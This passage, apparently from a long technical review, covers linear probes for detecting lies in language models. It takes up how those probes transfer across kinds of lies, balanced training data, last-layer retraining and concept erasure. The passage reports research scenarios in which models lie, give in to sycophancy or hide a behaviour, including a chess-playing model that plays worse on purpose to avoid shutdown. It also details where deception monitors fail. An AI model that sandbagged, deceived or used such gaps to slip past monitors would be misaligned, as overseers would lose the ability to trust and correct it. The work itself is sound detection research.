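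cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)],

where w_A is the probe from the training domain, w_B is a probe trained on the test domain, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations.

For example, let w_A = (1, 10) and w_B = (1, −10). Their ordinary cosine is −0.98, so they look like opposites. But if the first coordinate has variance 1 and the second has variance 0.0001, their Mahalanobis cosine is +0.98, and the two probes rank almost all examples the same way.

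Across pairs of domains, the Mahalanobis cosine predicted transfer AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. This is less surprising than it looks, because the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores (its numerator is their covariance). If w_B classifies the test domain almost perfectly, a probe whose scores correlate with those of w_B must also correlate with the labels. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *The Geometry of Lies*. In their tests, the Mahalanobis cosine reached an R² of 0.82, and the plain correlation between a detector's scores and the labels reached 0.93.

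The measure is useful for showing that two directions with a low ordinary cosine can be nearly the same detector. Researchers can't use it to anticipate a new kind of lie, because computing it requires a probe already trained on that kind.

### Separating general from specific directions

To find directions of different generality, Ying and colleagues extended iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, removes its direction from the activations and repeats. Their version, Stratified INLP, has these steps:

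1. Train a probe on all domains together, remove its direction and train again on what remains. Each round gives another general direction, perpendicular to the earlier ones.
2. Do the same for groups of domains that still share information.
3. Within each remaining domain, train probes on that domain alone.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading, and the next four also worked across domains. After the researchers removed these shared directions, single-domain probes still classified their own domain well but were near chance on most others. Other directions were between general and domain-specific. When the researchers erased the information about one type of truth and retrained the probes on another, the retrained probes still worked on some domains but failed on others.

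The general directions worked well for detection but poorly for steering. Ying and colleagues added directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured the ratio of the probability of the correct answer to that of a wrong answer of the same kind. Domain-specific directions raised this ratio by about 5 percent on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7 percent. The effects are small, and the test favours directions learned from facts. The sycophancy-specific direction lowered the ratio more than the general one did, which fits the researchers' suggestion that the general direction is a mixture of specific ones, only some of which affect factual answers.

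The arrangement of these directions also changes during training. In the base versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models, before post-training, probes trained on plain statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 and 0.59. Ying and colleagues think this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the comparison doesn't show causation. In the Qwen models, the shift appeared only with a stronger penalty on large probe weights. Still, developers who test a probe's transfer on one version of a model should probably retest it after further training.

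### Twelve settings and the lies left out

Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. Most came from 12 settings designed to make a model lie in its own words. In one, a model playing chess learns that it will be shut down if its rating passes 1,200, and chooses a worse move. In another, the model picks a wrong answer because it is marked with a star, then explains its choice without mentioning the star.

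To label a reply, the researchers first asked the question neutrally to record what the model believed, then asked it again under pressure. If the two answers contradicted each other, they treated the reply as a candidate lie, and GPT-5 reviewed the candidates with access to the ground truth. This review changed about 25 percent of the labels overall and 46 percent for self-sycophancy, where a model judges a message differently if it appears to be the model's own. Many of the original sycophancy labels probably recorded random changes of answer. The reviewed labels aren't fully reliable either. On ten examples of each kind, GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on all ten for sycophancy but on only seven for unfaithful reasoning and six for games.

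They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer, with a single letter, whether the reply was a lie. They trained on half of the lie types and tested on the other half. AUROC on the trained types rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on the held-out types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75. Combining more datasets did not improve this, and most of the gain came within the first 400 examples.

Purely random label errors can't explain the gap. If a share η of the labels in a balanced test set is flipped at random, even a perfect lie detector has an AUROC of only 1 − η. A score of 0.95 therefore implies random errors in at most about 5 percent of labels. But a detector can learn systematic errors. If every agreement with the user is labeled a lie, a detector of agreement will score well on sycophancy and be useless elsewhere.

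The pattern of transfer supports this explanation. A detector trained on false denials of the ability to produce ASCII art also worked on playing chess badly on purpose, which likewise involves pretending to be unable to do something. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play, and those trained on other lies almost never detected sandbagging. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lie.

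Prompting a larger model often worked better than fine-tuning a smaller one. Without task-specific training, Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, while Gemma 3 27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the lie and the prompt. Models also did better when asked whether another AI had lied than when asked about themselves. But these scores partly reflect how much the transcript reveals. In the multi-turn debates, for instance, the system prompt contains an explicit instruction to lie.

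### Two tests that look alike

| | Ying and colleagues | Hopkins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Linear probe on activations | Model fine-tuned to say whether a reply was a lie |
| Main models | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3, up to 27B |
| Training text | Mostly statements supplied to the model | Mostly replies that models wrote under pressure |
| Test after joint training | New examples from the trained domains | Lie types left out of training |
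| Result | High on all domains | AUROC of 0.70–0.75 |

The detector of Hopkins and colleagues also did well on new examples of the types it was trained on, so the two groups' results agree on the only test they both ran. Their methods also differ, and in the Redwood contests fine-tuning and probing often favoured different features.

A simple model shows how far apart the two tests can be. Suppose that in domain d a lie shifts the activations by c·g + u_d, and an honest reply shifts them by the same amount in the opposite direction. Here g is shared by all domains and u_d belongs to domain d alone. All these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and c sets the size of the shared part. A difference-of-means probe trained on D domains then points along

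w = c·g + (u₁ + … + u_D)/D.

With noise of standard deviation σ in every direction, the distance from the midpoint to either class average, measured in units of the score's noise, is

√(c² + 1/D) / σ in a trained domain, and

c² / (σ√(c² + 1/D)) in a new one.

The table gives the resulting AUROC for σ = 0.5.

| Training and test | Nothing shared (c = 0) | Some sharing (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| One domain, tested on itself | 1.00 | 1.00 |
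| One domain, tested on another | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Five domains, tested on one of them | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Five domains, tested on a sixth | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The five-domain probe scores 0.90 on each domain even when the domains have no direction in common, because it can add up five unrelated directions. A high score from a probe trained on all the domains is therefore weak evidence that a shared honesty feature exists.

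The perpendicular general directions that Ying and colleagues found are somewhat better evidence of a shared direction. If each domain had only one private direction and the domains shared nothing, a second direction perpendicular to w could not point the right way in every domain, because its components along u₁ to u_D would have to add up to zero. But it could if each domain had several private directions, and Ying and colleagues extracted four for each.

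### What happens on a sixth dataset

Al Zami and colleagues ran the test that follows from the model, comparing probes trained on one dataset with probes trained on several. They used Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues that contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open-weight models, divided into seven datasets. For Llama 3.3 70B, they took five of these datasets and added the contrasting instructions as a sixth. Probes trained on a single set averaged 0.983 on that set and 0.732 on the others. Probes trained on five sets together averaged 0.850 on the sixth.

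These numbers are close to the right-hand column of the table, but a rough match is easy to get because c and σ can be chosen freely. More importantly, pooling helped on data the probe was not trained on, unlike in the experiments of Hopkins and colleagues. The results may differ because the probes left the model unchanged, or because these six datasets have more in common than the 12 settings do.

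One dataset pulled the average down, in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question even though it has been shown to know it. Without this dataset, the pooled probes averaged 0.915. The benchmark's own probe, trained on contrasting instructions, scored 1.00 on a game where the model tries to convince the user of something false, but 0.12 on these denials.

A probe trained on the denials can usually recognise them. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on Mistral Small 24B. An ordinary probe trained on other data scored 0.13 to 0.14 on the denials, depending on the layer, while probes trained on the same dataset scored 0.94 to 0.95. These scores aren't quite comparable, because the same-dataset probes read the activations after a follow-up question. On average, more flexible probes trained on other data did no better than linear ones.

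But the high scores don't show that these probes recognise lying. Al Zami and colleagues note that 125 of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset are denials of knowledge, so a rule that flags every denial has an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. The AUROC of their copy of the instruction-trained probe rose from 0.109 at layer 20 to 0.936 at layer 40. Among replies that all read "I do not know the answer.", it scored 0.779. Even at layer 40, it flagged none of the 139 lies when the threshold was set to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat.

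Detectors also do worse when models are trained to lie rather than prompted to. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, fine-tuned 13 models to hide a behaviour and used the models' written reasoning to check that they knew about it. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest replies) fell to 0.52 and 0.50 for two earlier kinds of detector, where guessing gives 0.50. A probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" reached 0.65. Cooney and colleagues also doubt that most earlier models of this kind believed the opposite of what they said, and they found label noise in the harm-pressure part of Liars' Bench, which includes the denials. Some failures to transfer may therefore be due to problems with the tests rather than the detectors.

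They also found an error in how the released code from the original work on deception probes set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of deceptive replies caught at a 1 percent false positive rate from at least 96 percent to 73.2 percent.

### Matching the probe to the lie

If no single probe covers every kind of lie, one could use several. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and trained a probe on each. Across ten evaluation datasets, the probe trained on the standard pair averaged 0.689. The single probe that did best on separate validation examples averaged 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

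The larger gain is partly an artefact, because Natarajan and colleagues picked each winning probe using the same labels they then scored it on. To check how much was luck, they split each dataset in half, picked the best probe on one half and checked whether it was also the best on the other. It was in 45 percent of cases, compared with about 6 percent by chance. So the differences between probes are real, but the best probe is often hard to identify even with labels from the same dataset.

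A monitor won't have such labels and would have to guess the type of lie. In artificial scenarios where the researchers knew the type, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases, but it was among the top three probes in only 8. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick and white lie formed one cluster, with an average correlation of 0.85. The 16 types therefore seem to correspond to fewer than 16 distinct directions.

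Even the best-matched probes scored far below probes trained directly on each evaluation dataset, which reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The near-perfect scores don't show whether the instruction pairs miss a deception feature that a probe could detect, or the directly trained probes use shortcuts within each dataset.

### One feature or several

A language model may have a single honesty feature that probes keep missing because they learn other features correlated with it in the training data. Alternatively, the word "honesty" may cover several features that are correlated in some datasets.

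The best evidence for a single feature comes from experiments that improve transfer without adding the new kind of lie to the training data. Yoo and Skapars trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-play and tested them on other deception datasets. They split the activations into principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variation, and searched for a small subset to keep. They used labels from the test domain to choose the subset, but trained the probe's weights only on role-play.

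| Components available to the probe | Insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Subset chosen with test-domain labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Subset chosen by a language model from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |

About 15 components were enough to get the result in the second row. The role-play data therefore contained a direction that works elsewhere, but the role-play labels were not enough to identify it. Selecting the components that the role-play probe relied on most gave no improvement over using the full activations. This is expected from the impossibility results, and the environment-counting theorem suggests that adding a few more domains would only partly help.

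Small changes in format can also make a probe miss a feature that is still there. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes trained on short conversations ending in a lie did poorly when the conversation continued after the lie. Adding a fixed closing sentence that asked the model to consider whether the conversation contained lies greatly improved transfer. A closing sentence about counting letters also helped, though less, so part of the problem was that the probe read activations from different final words.

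Von Klinski and colleagues got a large improvement by training on questions where the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer, so that a true answer is disobedient. These were part of a training set of simple facts on three topics. On true and false answers after the same persona prompt, their probe scored 0.976, compared with 0.438 for their copy of the instruction-based probe. A similar probe trained without the disobedient examples scored 0.885 on that test, but only 0.105 on the bracket test, where the new probe scored 1.000. This suggests that literal falsehood, at least, is close to a single feature that a probe can find when the training data separate it from obedience.

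Evidence from role-play is more mixed. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that probes transfer better when restricted to the main directions along which a model's personas differ. Al Zami and colleagues built a direction from the difference between deceptive and honest personas, without any labelled lies. On Llama it averaged 0.916, well above the single-dataset probes. On Qwen 2.5 72B it averaged 0.453, below those probes' 0.559. It did no better than the best random directions on Llama's identically worded denials, so some of its success came from differences in wording.

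Several results are hard to reconcile with a single feature. After Ying and colleagues removed the directions shared across domains, directions specific to one domain remained, and some of them had the opposite effect on the model's answers from the general direction. Sycophantic lying stayed far from plain falsehood even in base models. Even a well-located feature for literal falsehood can't match the expectation-inverted labels.

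Partial overlap fits the evidence better than either extreme. When Ying and colleagues estimated how many domains each direction serves, most of the capacity went to directions shared by three to six domains. If so, adding settings should help with new lies that resemble the old ones, as it did on Liars' Bench, and help little with other lies. One could check this by training probes on two, four, eight and then more settings, always testing on a kind of lie left out of training. If there is one feature and the probes locate it badly, the score on the left-out kind should keep rising towards the score of a probe trained on that kind. If there are several features, it should level off below that score.

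## Balanced data and retraining only the last layer

Researchers can improve an honesty probe by adding new kinds of lie to its training data, or by keeping the same kinds of data and changing the weight of each combination of label and spurious feature. On Waterbirds and CelebA, reweighting worked better than searching for stable features, but it requires labels for the spurious feature on at least part of the data.

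### Training for the worst group

ERM minimises the average loss, so the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land have little influence on it. Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, minimises the loss of whichever group does worst. Sagawa and colleagues write the objective as

min over θ of max over g of R_g(θ),

where θ stands for the network's weights and R_g for the average loss on group g. They want a classifier that does well on every possible mixture of the groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, which can't exceed the largest of them, so the worst mixture is simply the worst group. Every training example needs a group label, but the finished classifier sees only the image.

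Training for the worst environment didn't help in the regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues, because the spurious variable predicted well in both environments. Groups differ from those environments because all examples in a group share the same label and the same spurious feature. A classifier that relies on the background misclassifies every waterbird on land, and good results on the other groups can't offset those errors.

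Even so, Group DRO did little for networks trained in the usual way. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test images, in percent.

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual length and penalty | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Stopped early | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

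A network trained for that long fits every training image, so its loss is close to zero in every group and the ERM and Group DRO objectives hardly differ. It does badly on the rare groups only when tested on new images. A strong penalty or early stopping keeps the network from fitting every training image, and the objective then determines which groups it makes errors on. With early stopping on Waterbirds, ERM classified 7.1 percent of the worst group's training images correctly, and Group DRO classified 74.2 percent correctly.

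### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a cheaper method, Deep Feature Reweighting:

1. Train a network on the unbalanced data with ERM.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, which is a linear classifier on the features that the other layers compute.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one, fitted by logistic regression on a small held-out set with equal numbers from every group.

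Retraining only the last layer can work only if the frozen layers contain the target feature. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the Waterbirds test images with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8 to 93.7 percent for the ERM network, and from 38.4 to 94 percent for a network trained without counterexamples. Both networks could recognise the birds, but their last layers gave the background too much weight. The networks had been pretrained on a large collection of other photographs, which may have taught them about birds, although the researchers report similar results on other datasets without such pretraining.

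They also found that the network's scores for a Waterbirds image are close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The formula for a contaminated difference-of-means direction assumes the same kind of addition.

Later researchers noticed that retraining the last layer sometimes helped even when the held-out data used for retraining was as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They first suspected neural collapse, in which a network late in training maps all images of a class to nearly the same point. The largest group would dominate that point and bias the last layer. Held-out images don't collapse this way, so a last layer retrained on them might learn a wide-margin boundary that depends less on the background.

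Their experiments didn't support this explanation. On four benchmarks, collapse did not seem to happen within the normal length of training. The new layer approached the maximum-margin solution extremely slowly, and the size of the margin predicted group accuracy poorly.

Group balance explained the results much better. Retraining gave no improvement over ERM when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, but worst-group accuracy rose sharply when the held-out set was better balanced. Two methods that seemed to succeed without group labels turned out to balance the groups indirectly. One gives each held-out example a weight proportional to e^(−γp), where p is the probability that the first network assigned to the correct label. Examples that contradict the spurious feature tend to have a low p, so they get more weight.

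The lemma by Kumar and colleagues concerns the maximum-margin probe. Because convergence is slow, a probe trained for an ordinary number of steps may still be far from that solution.

### When the features are missing or mixed

Retraining the last layer on balanced data can't recover a feature that the frozen layers don't contain. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images whose top half shows a simple digit and whose bottom half shows the object that determines the label. When the digit agreed with the label in 95 or 99 percent of the training images, logistic regression on the frozen features could still identify the object almost as well as a network trained on the object alone. When the digit and label always agreed, this still worked well if the object was another digit or a garment, but not if it was a car or a truck, which is much harder to recognise.

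Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the method on Waterbirds, where accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 72.9 to 92.6 percent. They then tried it on photographs of skin lesions, where nearly half of the benign training images showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin and none of the malignant ones did. The table gives accuracy in percent.

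| Group | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

The lowest accuracy in any group rose from 64.4 to 77.7 percent. The retrained classifier missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. Heat maps showed that some of the network's features responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch. Others responded to the lesion unless a patch was present, when they responded to the patch instead. Retraining kept some of these mixed features.

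Le and colleagues suggest that either logistic regression selects features poorly or the network never learned the lesions well enough, but they did not test which. The balanced set also had at most 240 images. Because no malignant image had a patch, the researchers pasted patches onto some. After retraining, accuracy in both classes was higher with a patch than without one, which could mean the classifier learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

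### Four groups of transcripts

Fitting a linear probe on a language model is like last-layer retraining, but without first training the whole network on the unbalanced data. The model's layers stay frozen, and logistic regression fits one linear layer on top. If the finding by Hill and colleagues carries over, the balance of the probe's training data should matter more than the fitting method. Probes also have an advantage, because the unbalanced data never shaped the frozen layers.

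Suppose a researcher has 500 lies and 500 true replies, and most of the lies come from role-play. A "format-only" classifier labels a reply a lie whenever the prompt sets up a role.

| Group | Examples | Weight of each | Total weight | Format-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, role-play | 450 | 0.56 | 250 | All correct |
| Lie, plain prompt | 50 | 5 | 250 | All wrong |
| Truth, role-play | 50 | 5 | 250 | All wrong |
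| Truth, plain prompt | 450 | 0.56 | 250 | All correct |

Without weights, the format-only classifier is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, or 90 percent. The weights in the table reduce its accuracy to 50 percent and its AUROC from 0.90 to 0.50. A classifier that uses the honesty feature and is right 85 percent of the time in every group scores 85 percent with or without the weights, so it scores higher than the format-only classifier only with the weights.

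For a difference-of-means probe, the weights lower the contamination δ from 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to zero.

Reweighting the examples may affect logistic regression less. When a probe can fit every example, its losses approach zero however the examples are weighted, as happened with Group DRO on fully trained networks. Two remedies are to penalise large probe weights strongly or to discard examples until each group has 50, though discarding leaves only 200 of the 1,000. Fifty counterexamples of each kind may also be too few for lying, which was among the weakest features in the Redwood contests. Reweighting cannot balance the contrasting instructions used to train the original deception probe, because two of the four groups are empty.

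### Pairs that differ only where it counts

A researcher who writes the training data can balance it from the start. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, a study from Anthropic and the University of Washington, did this with minimal pairs, which are two examples that differ only in the part that decides the label. They built six datasets, each with up to a million labelled examples:

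| Task | What changes within a pair |
|---|---|
| Truth | The answer in a factual statement |
| Sycophancy | The claim that the user makes and the assistant agrees with |
| Policy violation | The rule shown next to the same content |
| General harm | A few words that make a request harmful or harmless |
| Jailbreak | The same request words, inside text that pushes the model to comply |
| Prompt injection | The same request words, inside data that an agent reads |

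In one harm pair, the harmful version asks how to print passable banknotes, and the harmless one asks about stage money. Existing public datasets needed this kind of pairing because a classifier that only counted words reached AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00 on 14 of them.

Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They measured the probe error E = 1 − AUROC and found that, with enough labels, it follows a power law in the number of parameters N, in billions:

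E(N) = A · N^(−α).

For truth judgements in the Qwen2.5 models, A is 0.147 and α is 0.216, so doubling the model's size cuts the error by about 14 percent. The measured error fell from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.056 in the largest. Across the six tasks, α ranged from 0.16 for policy violation to 0.41 for general harm. With a limited number of labels D, the error is roughly

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N),

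where B is about 3,400 for truth. For the 7-billion-parameter model and 10,000 labels, this gives an error of 0.14, of which 0.095 would remain however many labels one added. The formula is approximate, with a typical deviation of 0.03 from the measurements.

All of these errors come from each dataset's own test set. For truth and sycophancy, the test set used relations missing from the training data, so a probe had to judge who is married to whom without having seen any statement about marriage. This is harder than judging new examples of familiar relations, but Wu and Wei report no test of a probe trained on one dataset and applied to another. A safety team therefore can't use the power law to predict how well a probe will transfer.

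Some cues remained after the pairing. In the harm pairs, "never" tended to appear on the harmful side. After the researchers edited many of the pairs, "never" still appeared only on the harmful side in 7,377 more pairs than it appeared only on the other side, out of about 520,000 pairs. On statements about a person's given name, a classifier that read the text reached an AUROC of 0.85, apparently by using spelling. For example, the true given name for Genichi Kawakami is written "Gen'ichi", which resembles the full name, while the false one is "Angelo".

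A minimal pair can also hold too much fixed. In the sycophancy dataset, the assistant agrees with the user in both versions, and only the truth of the user's claim changes. A probe that detects false claims would do well even if it didn't detect any tendency to give in. To make sure the models knew the facts, Wu and Wei kept only the pairs that a small model judged correctly. About one pair in eight passed, whereas one in four would have passed with random answers, so the small model may have known fewer of these facts than the filter suggests. None of the six datasets contains a lie that the model chose to tell, and swapping a word in a finished transcript cannot produce one.

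### Varying the style

A probe can fail when a feature changes, even if that feature had no correlation with the label in training. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Sachin Kumar (2026) trained linear deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the writing style changed. Probes trained on several styles averaged AUROCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles that were not in their training data.

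If the clean data had one style throughout, style could not have predicted the label, and no reweighting would have changed the probe. The data lacked variation in style, and without it, training does not penalize a probe for using a direction along which style changes. The success on unseen styles is encouraging because it suggests that training on a few variations of a spurious feature can protect against others of the same sort. But the probes also failed to transfer between domains of deception, which Sachin Kumar attributes to differences in the directions themselves rather than a poor choice of layer.

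### When lies are scarce

Developers may have thousands of honest transcripts and only a few confirmed lies. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, compared training probes with as many negative examples as positive ones to training them with all the negatives available. With 1 to 10 positives, using all the negatives raised the AUROC of the best probes by 0.045 on average for spam and by 0.055 for dishonest answers under pressure.

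This concerns the balance between classes, which is separate from the balance between groups. The extra negatives were less useful on new data. When the researchers applied the e-mail spam probes to text messages, the extra negatives raised AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered the share of spam caught at a 1 percent false positive rate by 0.031. One possible reason is that adding ordinary e-mail gives a better estimate of what ordinary e-mail looks like but doesn't help separate spam from the other peculiarities of the collection.

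Researchers can also improve group balance by choosing which honest examples to include. Suppose nine of ten known lies occurred in role-play. If nine in ten honest examples also come from role-play, δ is zero, and the correlation between lying and role-play is removed without adding more lies. However, the probe would still be trained on only one lie outside role-play.

Another option is to have a language model write more positive examples. In the spam experiments, tripling the positives this way worked best on average across the probes, but adding many more made the probes worse, particularly when there were very few real examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to learn the style of the generated text, which would be a new spurious feature.

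### Guessing the groups

Researchers can balance only the features they know about. Balancing even those soon becomes impractical, because k yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no label make 2^(k+1) groups. Five features give 64 groups and ten give 2,048. A difference-of-means probe doesn't need all these groups to be balanced if the features' effects on the activations are additive. In that case, it is enough for each feature to be equally common among lies and true replies.

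Some methods try to find the groups without labels for the spurious feature. As Le and colleagues describe it, Just Train Twice trains an ordinary classifier, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second classifier, giving those examples more weight. In the example with four groups, a first classifier that follows the format misclassifies exactly the 100 examples in the two small groups. If each of them counts nine times, all four groups have the weight of 450 examples, and the second classifier learns from balanced data.

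But the method works only when the first classifier learns the wrong feature. If it learns honesty instead and is right 85 percent of the time in each group, its mistakes make up 15 percent of every group. Giving those mistakes extra weight therefore leaves the large groups with nine times the total weight of the small ones.

Creager and colleagues' environment inference method depends on its reference model in the same way, which is why it discarded the intended feature on MCOLOR. Their proof that the method finds the best split assumes the reference model relies only on the spurious feature, but the method also helped on Waterbirds, where the reference model used a mixture of features.

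Honesty probes meet this condition better than one might expect, because lying is a weak feature and a first probe is likely to follow something else. But the probe also has to make mistakes, and a probe with thousands of weights often makes none on its training data unless the researcher restricts it. If several spurious features are present, its mistakes mainly expose the strongest one. Kirichenko and colleagues also point out that researchers tuned these methods on validation data with many examples from the rare groups. The methods therefore still used some knowledge of the groups, and no such validation data exists for a lie that nobody has caught yet.

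### What balancing costs

A classifier that ignores a useful correlation loses accuracy for as long as the correlation lasts. In the example with four groups, if the proportions stay the same in use, a monitor that relies on format would be right 90 percent of the time, while one that relies on honesty would be right 85 percent of the time. Real classifiers show a similar loss. With early stopping, Group DRO lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 94.6 to 91.8 percent.

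Removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even in balanced data. Khani and Liang proved this in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2021) for linear regression with more parameters than examples. They also showed that removing one spurious feature can make a model depend more on others.

A small example shows how this can happen. Let the target be y = z₁ + z₂, and let the spurious feature be s = z₁ + 0.5z₂. In training, only z₁ varies and z₂ is always zero, so y, z₁ and s are equal. Among the linear predictors that fit this data, the one with the smallest weights splits the weight evenly between z₁ and s:

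0.5z₁ + 0.5s = z₁ + 0.25z₂.

On a new example with z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1, the right answer is 1 and the predictor gives 0.25, an error of 0.75. Without s, the predictor is z₁ alone, which gives 0, an error of 1. The spurious feature s carries some information about z₂ that the training data did not provide. If s were z₁ − 0.5z₂ instead, the predictor would give −0.25, and removing s would reduce the error from 1.25 to 1.

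For an honesty probe, z₂ could stand for a kind of lie that is missing from the training data. Removing a spurious feature would then hurt the probe if the feature also accompanies that kind of lie, and help if it tends to accompany the truth there. We can't tell which from the training data.

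## Erasing an unwanted feature from activations

Concept erasure removes a spurious feature from the activations, so that a probe trained afterwards can't use it. Balancing the data also aims to stop a probe from relying on the feature, but it leaves the activations unchanged. Both methods need labels for the spurious feature. For an honesty probe, a researcher could label each transcript by whether the prompt sets up a role, erase role-play from the activations, and train the probe on the edited activations.

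### Projecting out one probe after another

Removing the component of the activations along a probe's direction disables that probe, but a new probe can often find the same information along other directions. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats the removal until no new classifier does better than guessing. Ying and colleagues later extended INLP to sort truth directions. Ravfogel and colleagues used it to remove gender from word embeddings (vectors that represent single words). A linear classifier could at first distinguish male-biased from female-biased words perfectly, but after 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3 percent.

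### Making the averages equal

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows that, after erasure, no linear classifier can predict the feature better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same with and without the feature. Equivalently, the feature's label has zero covariance with every coordinate of the activation.

Equal averages are enough for any linear classifier and any convex loss, such as the usual logistic loss. The classifier's average loss is at least as large as it would be if every activation were replaced by the average for its class. When the class averages are equal, those replacements are all the same point, so the classifier can do no better than giving the same answer for every activation.

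Their eraser, also called LEACE, meets this condition with the smallest possible change to the activations, measured by average squared distance:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Here μ is the average activation, and W rescales the activations so they vary equally in all directions. P projects onto the directions in which the rescaled activations covary with the feature, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no feature, LEACE removes only one direction.

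INLP usually removes far more dimensions than LEACE. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, an early language model, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by guessing.

The size of the edit matters when researchers use erasure to test what a model relies on. Using LEACE to erase part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. A cruder method that also equalises the average activations across parts of speech raised it to 3.24. Using only the cruder method, Belrose and colleagues would have overestimated how much the model depends on part-of-speech information.

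LEACE's guarantee holds only for the data used to fit it and only against linear classifiers. If activations with the feature lie at −1 and +1 and those without it lie at 0, both groups can average zero, but squaring the values reveals the feature. In practice, a small neural network still recovered the gender of words with 85.0 percent accuracy after INLP. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used LEACE to erase facial attributes from the activations of four image models. On new CelebA photographs, linear probes for the erased attributes averaged AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.55, but small neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90.

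Linear erasure may therefore be enough when only a linear honesty probe uses the activations. It is much less effective at stopping a language model from using a feature, because the model's later layers are nonlinear. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that removing all nonlinearly recoverable information about a feature without damaging the activations is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

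### When a tilted probe does the erasing

INLP relies on its probes to identify the unwanted feature. But Kumar and colleagues proved that a max-margin probe can give weight to a correlated feature even when it could classify the examples without it. In Theorem 3.2, they derive what INLP then does to the activations.

Suppose that an activation has two coordinates, t for honesty and s for format, and that we want to erase format. A clean format probe would point along (0, 1), but the correlation has tilted it to (0.6, 0.8). Projecting out this direction gives

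t′ = 0.64t − 0.48s and s′ = 0.36s − 0.48t.

Suppose two replies both have t = 1, but one has s = 2 and the other has s = −2. Before the projection, a classifier that uses only the first coordinate gives them the same output. Afterwards, their first coordinates are −0.32 and 1.60, so the classifier misclassifies one because of its format. A second round would remove the one remaining direction and leave only zeros.

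The theorem describes three kinds of damage:

- **Mixing.** If the probe gives weight to both features, the first projection mixes them, and later projections can't undo this.
- **Removal.** If the probe gives weight only to the target feature, the first projection damages the target and leaves the unwanted feature intact.
- **Collapse.** Each round shrinks the activations, provided that the new probe points in a new direction along which they still vary. Enough rounds can erase everything.

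Collapse is unsurprising, since a d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. Mixing is more serious because it can happen in the first round.

Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Feature to erase |
|---|---|---|
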